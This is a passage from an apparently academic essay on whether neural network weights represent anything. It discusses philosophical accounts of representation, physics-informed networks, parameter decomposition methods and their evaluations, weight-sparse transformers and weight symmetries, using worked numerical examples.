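Up to three hours, each extra hour of light adds 2 cm. Beyond three hours, the second unit becomes active and each extra hour adds only 0.5 cm. This 0.5 is a slope with the same meaning as a regression coefficient, but it is the sum of 2 and −1.5 rather than one of the weights.

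The same thing happens in much larger networks. As Freeborn explains, when σ turns negative numbers into zero, the network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region it computes

output = A × input + b,

where A and b are fixed for that region. In effect, the network is a large collection of linear regressions joined at the edges. We could interpret the coefficients in A much as we interpret the botanist's, as long as we stay inside the region. But each coefficient is a sum over all the active routes from an input to the output, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. A single weight therefore affects many coefficients in many regions, and how much it affects them depends on other weights. In the seedling network we can still describe −1.5 as the change in slope at three hours. With several layers, there is usually no such simple description.

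### Learning from a model that represents only as a whole

We can still learn from a holistic model by querying it, but the meaning of its answers depends on how the engineers trained it. Suppose three seedlings with two hours of light grew 3, 4 and 8 cm. If training penalises the square of each error, the best single prediction for such seedlings is their average, 5 cm. Its squared errors are 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 14, while a prediction of 4 cm would give 17. So if training goes well and there are enough data, the network's output for a given input estimates the average outcome among cases with that input. This average is a property of the data distribution, which is how often different combinations of light, water and growth occur together.

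Freiesleben and colleagues build on this idea with what they call "property descriptors", procedures that take a whole trained model and estimate some property of the distribution, such as average growth at each level of light. They also want each estimate to come with a measure of its uncertainty. Sources of uncertainty include the training, since a different sample or random start would have produced a somewhat different network, and the limited number of cases the investigator has to average over.

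The queries have to stay near combinations that occur in the data. Suppose every brightly lit seedling in the greenhouse also received plenty of water. Two networks that agree on all the real seedlings could then give very different answers about a brightly lit, dry one, and there would be no basis in the data for choosing between them.

Causal conclusions require further knowledge and assumptions. Suppose an hour of light and a litre of water each add 1 cm of growth, but the gardeners always give an extra litre to seedlings that get an extra hour. A network that receives only the hours of light will learn that growth rises by 2 cm per hour. This correctly describes the greenhouse and is useful for predicting growth there. But someone who adds an hour of lamplight without extra water will get only 1 cm. To work out the effect of light alone, the botanist has to know about the watering and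 assume that nothing else differs systematically between bright and dark places.

In an argument discussed by Buijsman and Durán, Srećković and colleagues (2022) claim that machine learning can't provide causal explanations because it searches for correlations without a theory that would supply the causes. They also argue that the models are so opaque that scientists can't extract the correlations and design experiments to test them. The first claim is right but applies to regression too, since the botanist's coefficient of 2 doesn't identify causes either. The second underestimates what scientists can learn by querying a model. A botanist who finds that predicted growth rises with light can test that correlation with a lamp, even if she can't interpret the weights.

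### Sullivan's comparison with toy models

Scientists already use models whose parts look nothing like their targets. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine-learning models with toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealised. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation, in which people live on a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even when the preference is weak, the board ends up segregated. The model has no moving costs or institutional racism, and people can move to any empty square, so it is unlike any real city.

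Sullivan prefers James Nguyen's interpretative view, on which a model represents its target if an interpretation turns facts about the model into true claims about the target. On another view, Schelling's model fails to represent cities because it isn't similar enough to them. For toy models like Schelling's, Nguyen's interpretation has to weaken the claim, so "this board always ends up segregated" becomes "a city whose residents have a weak preference for similar neighbours is susceptible to segregation." Nguyen also gives the example of a photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted. It looks less like him than the original does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from both.

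Sullivan applies this to a network that Esteva and colleagues trained in 2017 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. The network requires images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the engineers had to resize the originals, and critics have argued that such changes undermine representation. On the interpretative view, resizing doesn't undermine representation as long as users know how to translate back from the resized image to the mole.

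Translating the network's weights takes more steps. First, an interpretability method has to identify which features of the image contributed most to the classification. Then someone has to connect those features to the disease, perhaps by concluding that certain differences in pigmentation indicate a susceptibility to melanoma. Sullivan's account therefore requires only that higher-level facts about the network translate into claims about moles, and individual weights need not represent anything.

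Many philosophers think that Schelling's model shows only how segregation could arise, because a model alone can't show that real cities became segregated this way. Sullivan says the same about most machine-learning models, which have what she calls "link uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether the model connects to its target in the right way. Reducing this uncertainty takes evidence from outside the model, which further study of the weights can't replace. If the melanoma network relies on pigmentation, for example, dermatologists who already know why pigmentation changes in melanoma can understand more from the network than people who know only that it is accurate.

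Schelling wrote the rule for moving, so we know exactly which fact about the board we are translating. But with the melanoma network, we have to discover the relevant fact, usually with an interpretability method that is itself an idealised model and may be wrong. Sullivan accepts this, and says that machine learning may depend on idealisation even more than toy models do. The interpretation also needs limits, because a sufficiently inventive one could extract true claims about melanoma from almost anything, just as a decoder that solves the equations of a process can make any network look like a good model of that process.

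### Boge and Kieval: what generic networks lack

In *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, Florian Boge (2022) doubts that learned parameters have the conceptual content that scientific models need. A physicist who writes λ in a decay equation already has the concept of a decay constant, which connects λ to half-lives, other experiments and nuclear theory. A weight has no such connections when training produces it. As Sullivan summarises Boge, such internal quantities have ambiguous meanings at best and none at worst. Boge worries that this could open a gap between discovery and explanation, because scientists might use a network to find a new pattern but lack the concepts to say what they had found.

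Duede and Sullivan could accept most of this, since neither needs individual weights to have content. Kieval goes further and argues that generic, off-the-shelf networks have trouble representing their targets even as wholes. One of the two families of theory he considers, substantive accounts, says that a model represents its target through some objective relation, such as similarity or shared structure. He argues that generic networks fail on these accounts because their users never assign parts of the model to features of the target. He makes the same objection to Sullivan, whose view he thinks still depends on such a mapping.

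On deflationary accounts, representation requires only that a scientific community can justify using the model to draw conclusions about the target, not that the two stand in any special relation. Kareem Khalifa and colleagues list five conditions the community must meet. The physics student with the decay equation, for example, must be able to derive a conclusion from the model (derivation), interpret its elements using background knowledge (characterisation), show that this interpretation can answer the question (relevance), and justify the measurements and parameter values (measurement). There must also be no known facts that undermine the conclusion. Kieval grants that users of networks can manage derivation, relevance and measurement. But they have no agreed way to interpret the network's elements, so they lack characterisation, and on this account the network doesn't represent.

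On Mauricio Suárez's looser account, the whole network might still count as a representation, if any practice of using one thing to draw conclusions about another is enough. Kieval thinks this comes close to making representation trivial. By that standard, a knee that reliably aches before rain might represent the weather. He finds neither account satisfactory, because the stricter one implies that some of the most successful tools in science don't represent anything, and the looser one leaves the word "representation" with little meaning.

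Kieval responds by counting theoretical restrictions, like AlphaFold2's triangle inequality, as "indirect characterisation". A flexible network can fit many regularities, including accidental ones in the training data. If a restriction fits the target, it rules out some of the accidental ones, which gives scientists some reason to think the remaining regularities are real. Kieval calls this reason defeasible, meaning that later evidence could defeat it.

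A case that Buijsman and Durán discuss shows why such restrictions might matter. Rasp and colleagues (2018) trained a network to replace a computationally demanding part of a climate simulation. It was accurate on test data but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training. Kawamleh (2021) argues that it failed because it didn't represent the causal processes of convection. Traditional models do represent such processes, Kawamleh argues, and so have physical constraints that protect them from overfitting. This is plausible, but the narrow range of the training data could also explain the failure. A network trained on warmer examples might have succeeded without representing convection any better.

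The triangle inequality restriction in AlphaFold2 gives us reason to trust the network about distances in a finished structure, but no reason to think it has learned how proteins fold. Buijsman and Durán quote Perrakis and Sixma (2021), who point out that AlphaFold2 can predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, even though the chain would never exist in nature on its own or without the iron-containing molecule it normally holds. They also quote Skolnick and colleagues (2021), who attribute AlphaFold2's success to an essentially complete library of known structures for single protein domains. If Skolnick and colleagues are right, AlphaFold2's accuracy is weaker evidence for the value of theory-based architecture than it appears.

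### A network with one physical parameter

The triangle inequality restricts a network without naming any physical quantity in it. A stronger kind of restriction adds a trainable number with a physical meaning, as in the "physics-informed neural networks" that Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced. Suppose a network takes a time t and outputs N(t), an estimate of how much of a radioactive substance remains. Alongside its ordinary weights, the designer adds one more trainable number, λ, and trains everything together to minimise

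average of (N(t) − reading)² + average of (dN/dt + λN)².

The first average covers the times at which there are readings, and is small when the network fits them. The second covers many other times as well, and is small when the curve obeys the decay law dN/dt = −λN. (The theory enters through the training objective here, not through the architecture, so this extends Kieval's proposal slightly.)

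If the substance halves every hour and the readings are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, both averages can reach zero only when λ is about 0.693. This λ represents the decay constant because the designer put it in the decay constant's place in a known law. The other weights are no easier to interpret than before, since many settings of them would produce the same curve with the same λ. So the model's representation is elementwise for λ and holistic for the other weights.

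Whether we should trust the fitted value depends first on whether the law is right. Suppose the sample actually contains the two substances from the first example, with total readings of 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854. The decay rate calculated from each pair of successive readings is 0.357 in the first hour, 0.278 in the second and 0.216 in the third. No single λ fits all three, so training gives a value of roughly 0.3, although the two substances' decay constants are 0.105 and 0.693. Retraining the network from different random starts would probably give about the same value every time, so comparing runs wouldn't reveal the mistake. The poor fit might, unless the readings were too noisy to show it.

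The data must also distinguish the parameter's effect from that of everything else in the equation. Suppose there is only one substance, but it also evaporates at a rate μ. The law becomes dN/dt = −(λ + μ)N, and the readings determine only the sum λ + μ. If the sum is 0.693, then λ = 0.6 with μ = 0.093 fits exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with μ = 0.193. Sealing the container or measuring μ separately would solve the problem.

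Other kinds of ignorance don't affect our estimate of λ. If the detector registers an unknown but fixed fraction of the substance, every reading shrinks by the same factor, and so do both sides of the decay law. We just can't recover how much substance there was at the start. The best check on λ is a separate measurement of the half-life, which is also how Freeborn's student justifies its value.

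### Freeborn's fractured understanding

Freeborn thinks that deep networks often do track real regularities, which puts him closer to Duede and Sullivan than to the sceptics. But he locates the relevant structure partly in the network's activations and the relations among them, not just in its inputs and outputs. His "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that what networks learn falls short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

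Under this ideal, a good scientific theory expresses its content in symbols that people can inspect and criticise. It is also reductive, deriving the phenomenon from something more fundamental, as Newton derived elliptical orbits from an inverse-square force. Finally, it unifies many phenomena under a few principles. According to Freeborn, deep networks are typically weak on all three. They are "symbolically misaligned", because their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the target. In the doughnut example, the formula for F contains a 2 and a 0.49, which give the size of the ring and the thickness of the dough, but nothing in training requires the network to have a separate number for either.

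A falling object illustrates why unity matters in a hypothesis. Near the Earth's surface, an object dropped from rest falls about 4.9 × t² metres in t seconds. A single measurement of 4.9 metres after one second fixes the constant in this formula, which then gives 19.6 metres after two seconds and 44.1 after three. Suppose a network instead approximates the curve with straight pieces, including one that joins the points at one and two seconds. That piece is accurate to within about a metre along its length, but if the network has no data beyond two seconds and continues the line, it will predict 34.3 metres after three. Evidence for one piece gives little support to its neighbours. Freeborn draws on Ioannis Votsis, who says that the parts of a unified hypothesis support one another and calls a hypothesis without such connections "monstrous".

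Real networks are probably less fractured than a list of unconnected lines, because the same weights help produce many pieces, so adjusting them for one region often changes others. How much this sharing reduces fracturing is an empirical question. Freeborn develops his account with four small examples, from areas such as geometry, algebra and games, in which the target is fully known. They can illustrate the hypothesis, but we can't infer from them how fractured a large weather or language model is.

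### Disagreements about networks and about a word

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Sullivan and Kieval could agree that an off-the-shelf network predicts well, that nobody can interpret its weights, and that any conclusion about the target needs outside evidence, and still disagree about whether the network represents the target. They would disagree because Sullivan accepts an interpretation of high-level facts about the network, while Kieval wants something closer to the established practice of interpreting a model's parts. Kieval himself says that philosophers developed their vocabulary for an older style of modelling, which deep learning has disrupted.

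Buijsman and Durán note that when neuroscientists use a network as a model of the brain, its units stand for neurons and its weights for the strengths of the connections between them. The same network with the same weights could classify galaxies in another laboratory, where nobody gives the weights that meaning. Whether a weight represents a synapse therefore depends on which account of representation is right, and no experiment on the network would settle that. If representation depends on what users assign, a weight can represent a synapse in the first laboratory and nothing in the second. If it depends on how training tied the weights to their target, the neuroscientists' decision can't give them a new content.

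Other disputes are factual. Kieval's proposal implies that a network with suitable theoretical restrictions should be more reliable than a generic one, and researchers can test this by training both on the same data and comparing them under new conditions. Evidence that large networks use a few general principles across their whole range would count against Freeborn's hypothesis. Duede's claim that we have no good reason to believe in stable local representations would fail if researchers identified parts of a network that keep the same meaning across inputs and showed that the network uses them.

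## The view that weights divide into separate mechanisms

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find separate mechanisms in a network's weights. Its developers accept that a single weight rarely has a meaning of its own, but they blame the way people have divided the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the sky is blue as an example. A language model's knowledge of this fact might involve many units in several layers, but a single component of the weights could still implement it. This component would have a value for every weight in the network, and subtracting it would change only the outputs that depend on the fact.

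Dividing the weights into separate mechanisms would answer Ramsey's objection that all of a network's know-how is superimposed in the same weights. Separate mechanisms could share weights, just as two notes played together share one sound wave and a listener can still tell them apart.

### Why the obvious units are poor candidates

A single weight is a poor candidate for a separate mechanism because it usually contributes to many computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can contribute differently to each of many circuits. Hidden units are only slightly better candidates, since many respond to several unrelated things. One reason may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. If two units represent five features,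 at least one unit must help represent more than one feature.

Dividing a network into attention heads causes a similar problem. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a small language model. One head in its second layer mostly attends to the previous token (a token is a word or part of a word). A researcher might label it "the previous-token head", but other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one component that spans all the heads, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown it. Describing the heads one by one would have split up a behaviour that belonged to the whole layer.

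We might therefore try to divide the whole list of weights directly, but there are many ways to split it, and nothing in the numbers favors one over another. For example, the list (3, 5) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 5), but also of (1, 4) and (2, 1).

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights according to which inputs they are needed for. It assumes that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. For example, a model presumably doesn't need its knowledge of the sky's colour to close a bracket. If a component of the weights is a separate mechanism, we should be able to remove it on some inputs without changing the output.

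### Splitting a matrix

In its current form, the method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces, each made of two lists of numbers, v and u. Given an input x, a piece multiplies u by the dot product of v and x and adds the result to the output. So v determines what the piece responds to, much as a fan-in does in the colour network, and u determines what it adds. The matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

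The pieces must also add up to the original weights. As few of them as possible should matter on any one input, and removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, must leave the output essentially unchanged.

Suppose a layer has the matrix W below and receives only two kinds of input, multiples of (1, 1) and multiples of (1, −1). W turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

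```
W = | 2  1 |     P = | 1.5  1.5 |     Q = |  0.5  -0.5 |
    | 1  2 |         | 1.5  1.5 |         | -0.5   0.5 |
```

Splitting W by columns gives each input unit its own piece. Another split is W = P + Q. Both use rank-one pieces that add up to W, but the splits behave differently on the two kinds of input.

| Piece | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| First column | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
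| Second column | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| P | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Q | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

Both column pieces matter on every input. If we split the weights into P and Q instead, each input needs only one piece, and we can remove the other without any effect. The method therefore selects P and Q. Each of the four weights still belongs to both pieces, since the 2 in the top left corner is 1.5 + 0.5 and the 1 beside it is 1.5 − 0.5. No single weight has a meaning on its own, even though the layer has two cleanly separate mechanisms.

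Without the third condition, the method would accept meaningless pieces. Suppose we add a piece R, with 1s in its top row and 0s below, and another piece −R to cancel it. The pieces still add up to W. On the input (1, 1), we can remove Q, R and −R together and still get (3, 3). But if we remove only −R, the output becomes (5, 3), so R and −R don't count as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worse case, in which we invent a piece for each training example that produces the right output by itself, then add one leftover piece so that all the pieces sum to the network's weights. Each input would need only one piece, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The third condition rules this out, because restoring the pieces for other examples would spoil the output.

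The right split also depends on the inputs. If the layer in the example received only multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column pieces would be the better choice, because each input would need just one of them. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the weights alone don't determine the mechanisms.

### From attributions to an adversary

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Braun and colleagues started from the principle that the best description of some data is the shortest. A unit-by-unit account of a network is fully accurate, but it is longer than necessary, and many of its parts have several meanings. They looked instead for simple components that add up to the network's weights, where only a few are needed for any given input.

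For each input, the method uses gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the weights change) to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then keeps the components with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest. In tests on three toy networks whose mechanisms were already known, including one that computed more functions than it had units and one whose functions spanned several layers, the method recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

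This version was hard to apply to larger networks. Each component was as big as the whole network, so a thousand components would take a thousand times the network's memory. Researchers also had to choose how many components to keep, and the gradients only approximated the effect of removing a component.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced later in 2025, addressed these problems. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) explains the changes. The method replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece needs only 3,840 numbers. A small auxiliary network learned to predict how important each piece is on each input, which removed the need to fix the number of active pieces in advance. Training also partly removed each unimportant piece, by a random amount, so the important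 ones had to work however much of the others remained.

Christensen and Smith, who had discussed the method with its developers and contributed to their code, extended it to transformers. They first tested it on a two-layer network that reads a sequence in which a marker appears twice and has to output the token that followed the first marker. The known solution has two steps, and the decomposition recovered both. Five of the six decomposed matrices needed just one piece each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the token to copy, needed 11, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

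Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing a piece that was active only for "Woods" made the model much less likely to answer "golf". When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods", so the piece seems to support the step from athlete to sport but not the reverse. They warn that with so little data, training can write new computations into pieces that the real network leaves inactive, and they added a training condition to discourage this.

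Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random removals alone, a deliberate search could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal made the reconstruction worse than random. Random sampling seldom hits these combinations because they are rare. The group's 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, runs this search during training and requires the output to be preserved when the combinations it finds are removed. The search must use the same combination across many inputs, so that it exposes systematic faults instead of exploiting chance noise in one input. The method also penalises pieces that matter too often, because some earlier pieces had done two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the dot product was positive or negative.

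### A four-layer language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. They split 24 of its matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, mattered at each position in a text.

The prediction loss, for which lower is better, shows how well the pieces stand in for the network.

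| Pieces switched on | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Important pieces, others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 |

The gap between 2.71 and 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original network had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The few pieces that matter on each input therefore miss much of what the network learned later. The match to the original predictions also holds up only when the search for harmful removals is short. The divergence from those predictions (zero would be a perfect match) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and over 25 after 160 steps.

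The main alternatives are transcoders, which are wider, simpler networks trained to imitate the original network's layers. When each method was trained in its usual way, the pieces of the weights gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of parts in use. The pieces had an advantage in that comparison because they were trained to reproduce the network's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce its layers. When the training objectives were matched, the pieces no longer did better, though the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training objective.

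The decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether it had half or four times the standard number available. Transcoders, by contrast, use nearly all the parts they are given, often by splitting one general feature into several narrow ones. The stable count suggests that the network and its data limit the number of pieces, although similar counts don't guarantee that each run found the same ones.

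### A pronoun, a bracket and an edit

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces this prediction depends on, and found 150 that reproduced it fairly well even when the rest were adversarially removed. The two strongest routes through these pieces are easy to interpret. One uses attention in the last layer to carry information about femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns. Removing one piece on the first route from the full network changed its top prediction to "his".

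They then repeated the search with an easier test, in which all the other pieces stayed off. This time six pieces were enough, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the real network does. This result does not show that the six are the mechanism, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to restore. The other pieces include computations that favour different words, and the six do not suppress them. Researchers often identify circuits with this easier kind of test, and several small circuits can fit one behaviour.

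The corresponding set for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces, 95 of which are also in the set for the princess. The easier test again left six pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence through the prince's six pieces, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it predicts male pronouns by default.

In the second case study, the model reads "< u , v" and gives a closing angled bracket a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second and third layers carries information about the open bracket forward, and the second layer's output partly determines what the third layer attends to. Removing the third layer's attention outputs at the last position lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still seemed to represent that a bracket was open, but no longer which kind.

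These removals are good evidence about what the pieces do. The diagrams connecting the pieces are weaker evidence, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. Each diagram shows how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular sentence, but not the function that relates them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone.

If we understand what a piece does, we should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They left v alone, so that the piece would respond to the same contexts, and replaced u with numbers that favour the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same matrix by ordinary means. An adjustment trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text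 less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more, while one trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. They say they chose this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that at least one piece does what its label describes, but it does not yet show that decomposition is a good way to edit models.

### Tests on larger models

The method's developers made all these measurements on a small model of their own. A less favourable test came from the University of Florida in September 2026. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied adversarial decomposition to one matrix in each of three larger or better-known models. To measure how interpretable the pieces were, they showed a language model five snippets of text, with a given piece active in four of them, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing gives a score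 of 0.20.

| Model | Adversarial decomposition | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

On the two larger models, adversarial decomposition scored no better than guessing, or barely better. Discarding cases in which a piece had very little importance, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, didn't change this much. Cao and colleagues also tried to alter one feature of the activations by deleting the pieces with the most effect on it. This was no more precise than deleting random pieces when the pieces came from adversarial decomposition.

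This may not be a refutation, because Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival method and decomposed a single matrix per model, whereas Goodfire decomposed 24 together. Their method ties each piece to a feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. It drops the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the output survive arbitrary removals, so its higher scores may come partly from solving an easier problem. Still, nobody has shown that adversarial decomposition gives readable pieces in a model with billions of weights, and Cao and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that it may not.

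The rival method also has some causal support. Cao and colleagues used it to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved. The pieces the method found included one for repeated names, in a head already known to detect repetition. Deleting a pair of pieces from a later head largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name.

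The search for few pieces may also discard real mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms would be enough to produce the same answer, the method may mark one as unimportant because it favors fewer pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, looked for this problem in decompositions that cover only one kind of text. They found no sign of it in a decomposition for two Python libraries, but they found preliminary evidence that one for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, had missed some redundant mechanisms. Sharkey helped develop parameter decomposition, the method being tested.

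### Training networks to be readable

Engineers can try to keep mechanisms from overlapping during training, rather than separating them afterward. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. A unit with few connections can't take part in as many computations, so it should be easier to say what it does.

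Researchers compared sparse and ordinary models with similar prediction loss by deleting as much of each model as they could while it still performed a set of simple tasks. The parts that remained, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller on average in the sparse models. When the researchers deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the network couldn't do the task without it.

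*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are individually interpretable, far more than in dense models (those without forced zeros). If this holds up, whether a weight has its own meaning depends partly on how the network was trained. Ramsey's description of weights as hopelessly superimposed would then be true of ordinary networks but not of all networks.

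The main drawback of making most weights zero is that the network has fewer numbers to store what it learns, so we should expect it to predict less well than a dense network of the same dimensions. The follow-up paper reports only that such models retain "some language modeling capability".

A readable sparse model also doesn't explain the dense models that people already use. Gao and colleagues try to connect a sparse model to a dense one with "bridges", linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that predictions stay good when some layers come from one model and some from the other. This requires both models to carry compatible information between layers. The dense model could still compute that information differently within a layer, so a bridge doesn't let us read the dense weights directly.

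### Whether the parts were there to find

A sceptic can object that these methods impose parts on a network that has none. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, and a program that rewards pieces for mattering rarely will produce pieces like that. Bushnaq and colleagues call pieces that meet their conditions strong candidates for the network's real mechanisms, but note in a footnote that this requires first accepting that such mechanisms exist in networks beyond toy ones. They also say that a network couldn't be decomposed if it had no parts that do different things on different inputs.

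One reply is that the method could have failed to find a split in which each input needs only a few pieces. In the two-by-two example, the inputs on which a given piece has no effect all lie along a single line. If the inputs pointed in every direction, almost all of them would need both pieces, however we chose the split. So when about 2% of the pieces are enough for a typical input, we learn something about the network and its data. The steady number of pieces in use and the specific effects of removing particular pieces are further evidence of this.

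How much we learn depends on how well the conditions hold, and in the four-layer model they hold only roughly. Keeping just the important pieces raises the loss noticeably, and a longer search still finds removals that harm the model's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect resistance to such removals would be too strict, because idle mechanisms in superposition always add a little noise, which an unrestricted adversary could make add up in one direction. But they don't know how much resistance is enough.

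The method also lacks a principled measure of how simple a piece is. It minimises the weights in use on each input as a stand-in for finding a short description of the computation, and a different measure could favour different pieces. The evidence that this small model is partly modular is stronger than the evidence that these particular pieces are its modules. The poor scores on larger models could mean that the method doesn't scale, or that those models are less modular.

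### Mechanisms of the network and features of the world

Even a correct list of a network's mechanisms would be a set of what Kieval calls model-directed readings. In the four-layer model, a pair of pieces links forms of "to be" with an earlier "it", as in "it is unusual", and often does so even when the "it" belongs to an earlier, unrelated sentence. This finding is useful for understanding the model but would be a bad account of English grammar.

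A defender of this view can reply that it still makes more sense to interpret a mechanism as representing something about the world than to interpret a single weight that way. We can ask whether the default to "his" reflects how often male pronouns appear in the training text, and check by counting them. We couldn't ask this about one of the 67 million weights. This is an advantage, although the answer would come from the text and not from the weights.

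The method's criteria may also select a split that does not match the process. In the decay network, the recurrent weights form a matrix with 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The split that matches the physics has one piece for each substance. Because the sample always contains both substances, every update uses both pieces, so three hourly updates use six in all. Another split has one piece that contributes nothing at the starting values (1, 1) and another that contributes nothing at the next values (0.9, 0.5). It uses one piece for each of the first two updates and two for the third, or four in all. This split would score better on the method's criteria, though neither piece corresponds to a substance.

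More varied data would help. If the network received the starting amounts as inputs, and many of the samples contained only one substance, the physical split would need only one piece for each of those samples at every hour, so the method would favour it. The method can match its mechanisms to the process only if the data include cases in which parts of the process operate separately, and such cases may be hard to find for proteins or the weather.

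## How far behaviour determines the weights

Parameter decomposition and the comparison of fan-ins with spectra both start from one particular list of weights. But another list might compute the same function, as the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) do in the two-weight network. If an interpretation is true of one list and false of the other, the network's behaviour gives us no reason to accept it. How much this matters depends on how many lists compute the same function. For many nonlinear networks, surprisingly few do, as long as we know the output for every possible input. Far more lists fit what we know if the network is linear or if we know its outputs for only finitely many inputs.

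### Reordering, rescaling and flipping signs

A symmetry of the weights is a change to them that leaves the network's output exactly the same for every input. The simplest is reordering the units in a hidden layer. If we swap two units, along with all the weights into and out of them, the output doesn't change, because the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of three units has 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, and a layer of 80, the size in Townsend's larger face networks, has more than 10¹¹⁸.

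Rescaling works for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which use the most common σ, the one that turns negative numbers into zero. The seedling network had a ReLU that computed max(0, light − 3), with an outgoing weight of −1.5. If we double its incoming weight and its constant, it computes max(0, 2 × light − 6), and halving the outgoing weight to −0.75 cancels the change. With five hours of light, the unit's value changes from 2 to 4, but it still contributes −3 cm to the predicted growth. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so each ReLU has a continuous range of equivalent settings.

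Many older networks used tanh for σ, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), we can flip the signs of all the weights into a unit, including its constant, without changing the output if we also flip the signs of the weights out of it. For example, 2 × tanh(3x − 1) equals −2 × tanh(−3x + 1) for every x. With three hidden units, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose which to flip and six ways to order them, which gives 6 × 8 = 48 equivalent settings. We can't also rescale the weights, because tanh(2x) is not twice tanh(x), so the 48 settings are isolated points, not a continuous range.

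*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of other common components. Attention heads have a particularly large one. A head multiplies embeddings by one matrix to get "queries" and by another to get "keys", then takes dot products between the two. These dot products depend only on the product of the two matrices, so we can apply any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo) to the queries if we apply a compensating one to the keys. If each query has 64 numbers, the invertible matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries that we can choose freely without affecting the head's output.

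These changes usually alter the activations too, which complicates any comparison of what goes on inside two networks.

### What the output of a tanh network reveals

Symmetries show that behaviour can't fix the weights completely. It is harder to show that there are no other equivalent settings. Héctor Sussmann proved this in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous hidden units. A unit is superfluous if its outgoing weights are all zero, if its value never changes, or if another unit computes the same thing up to sign. In the last case, the network might compute 2 × tanh(x) + 3 × tanh(x), which depends only on the sum of 2 and 3, so 1 and 4 would give the same function. Without superfluous units, a network with three hidden tanh units has exactly 48 equivalent settings of that size.

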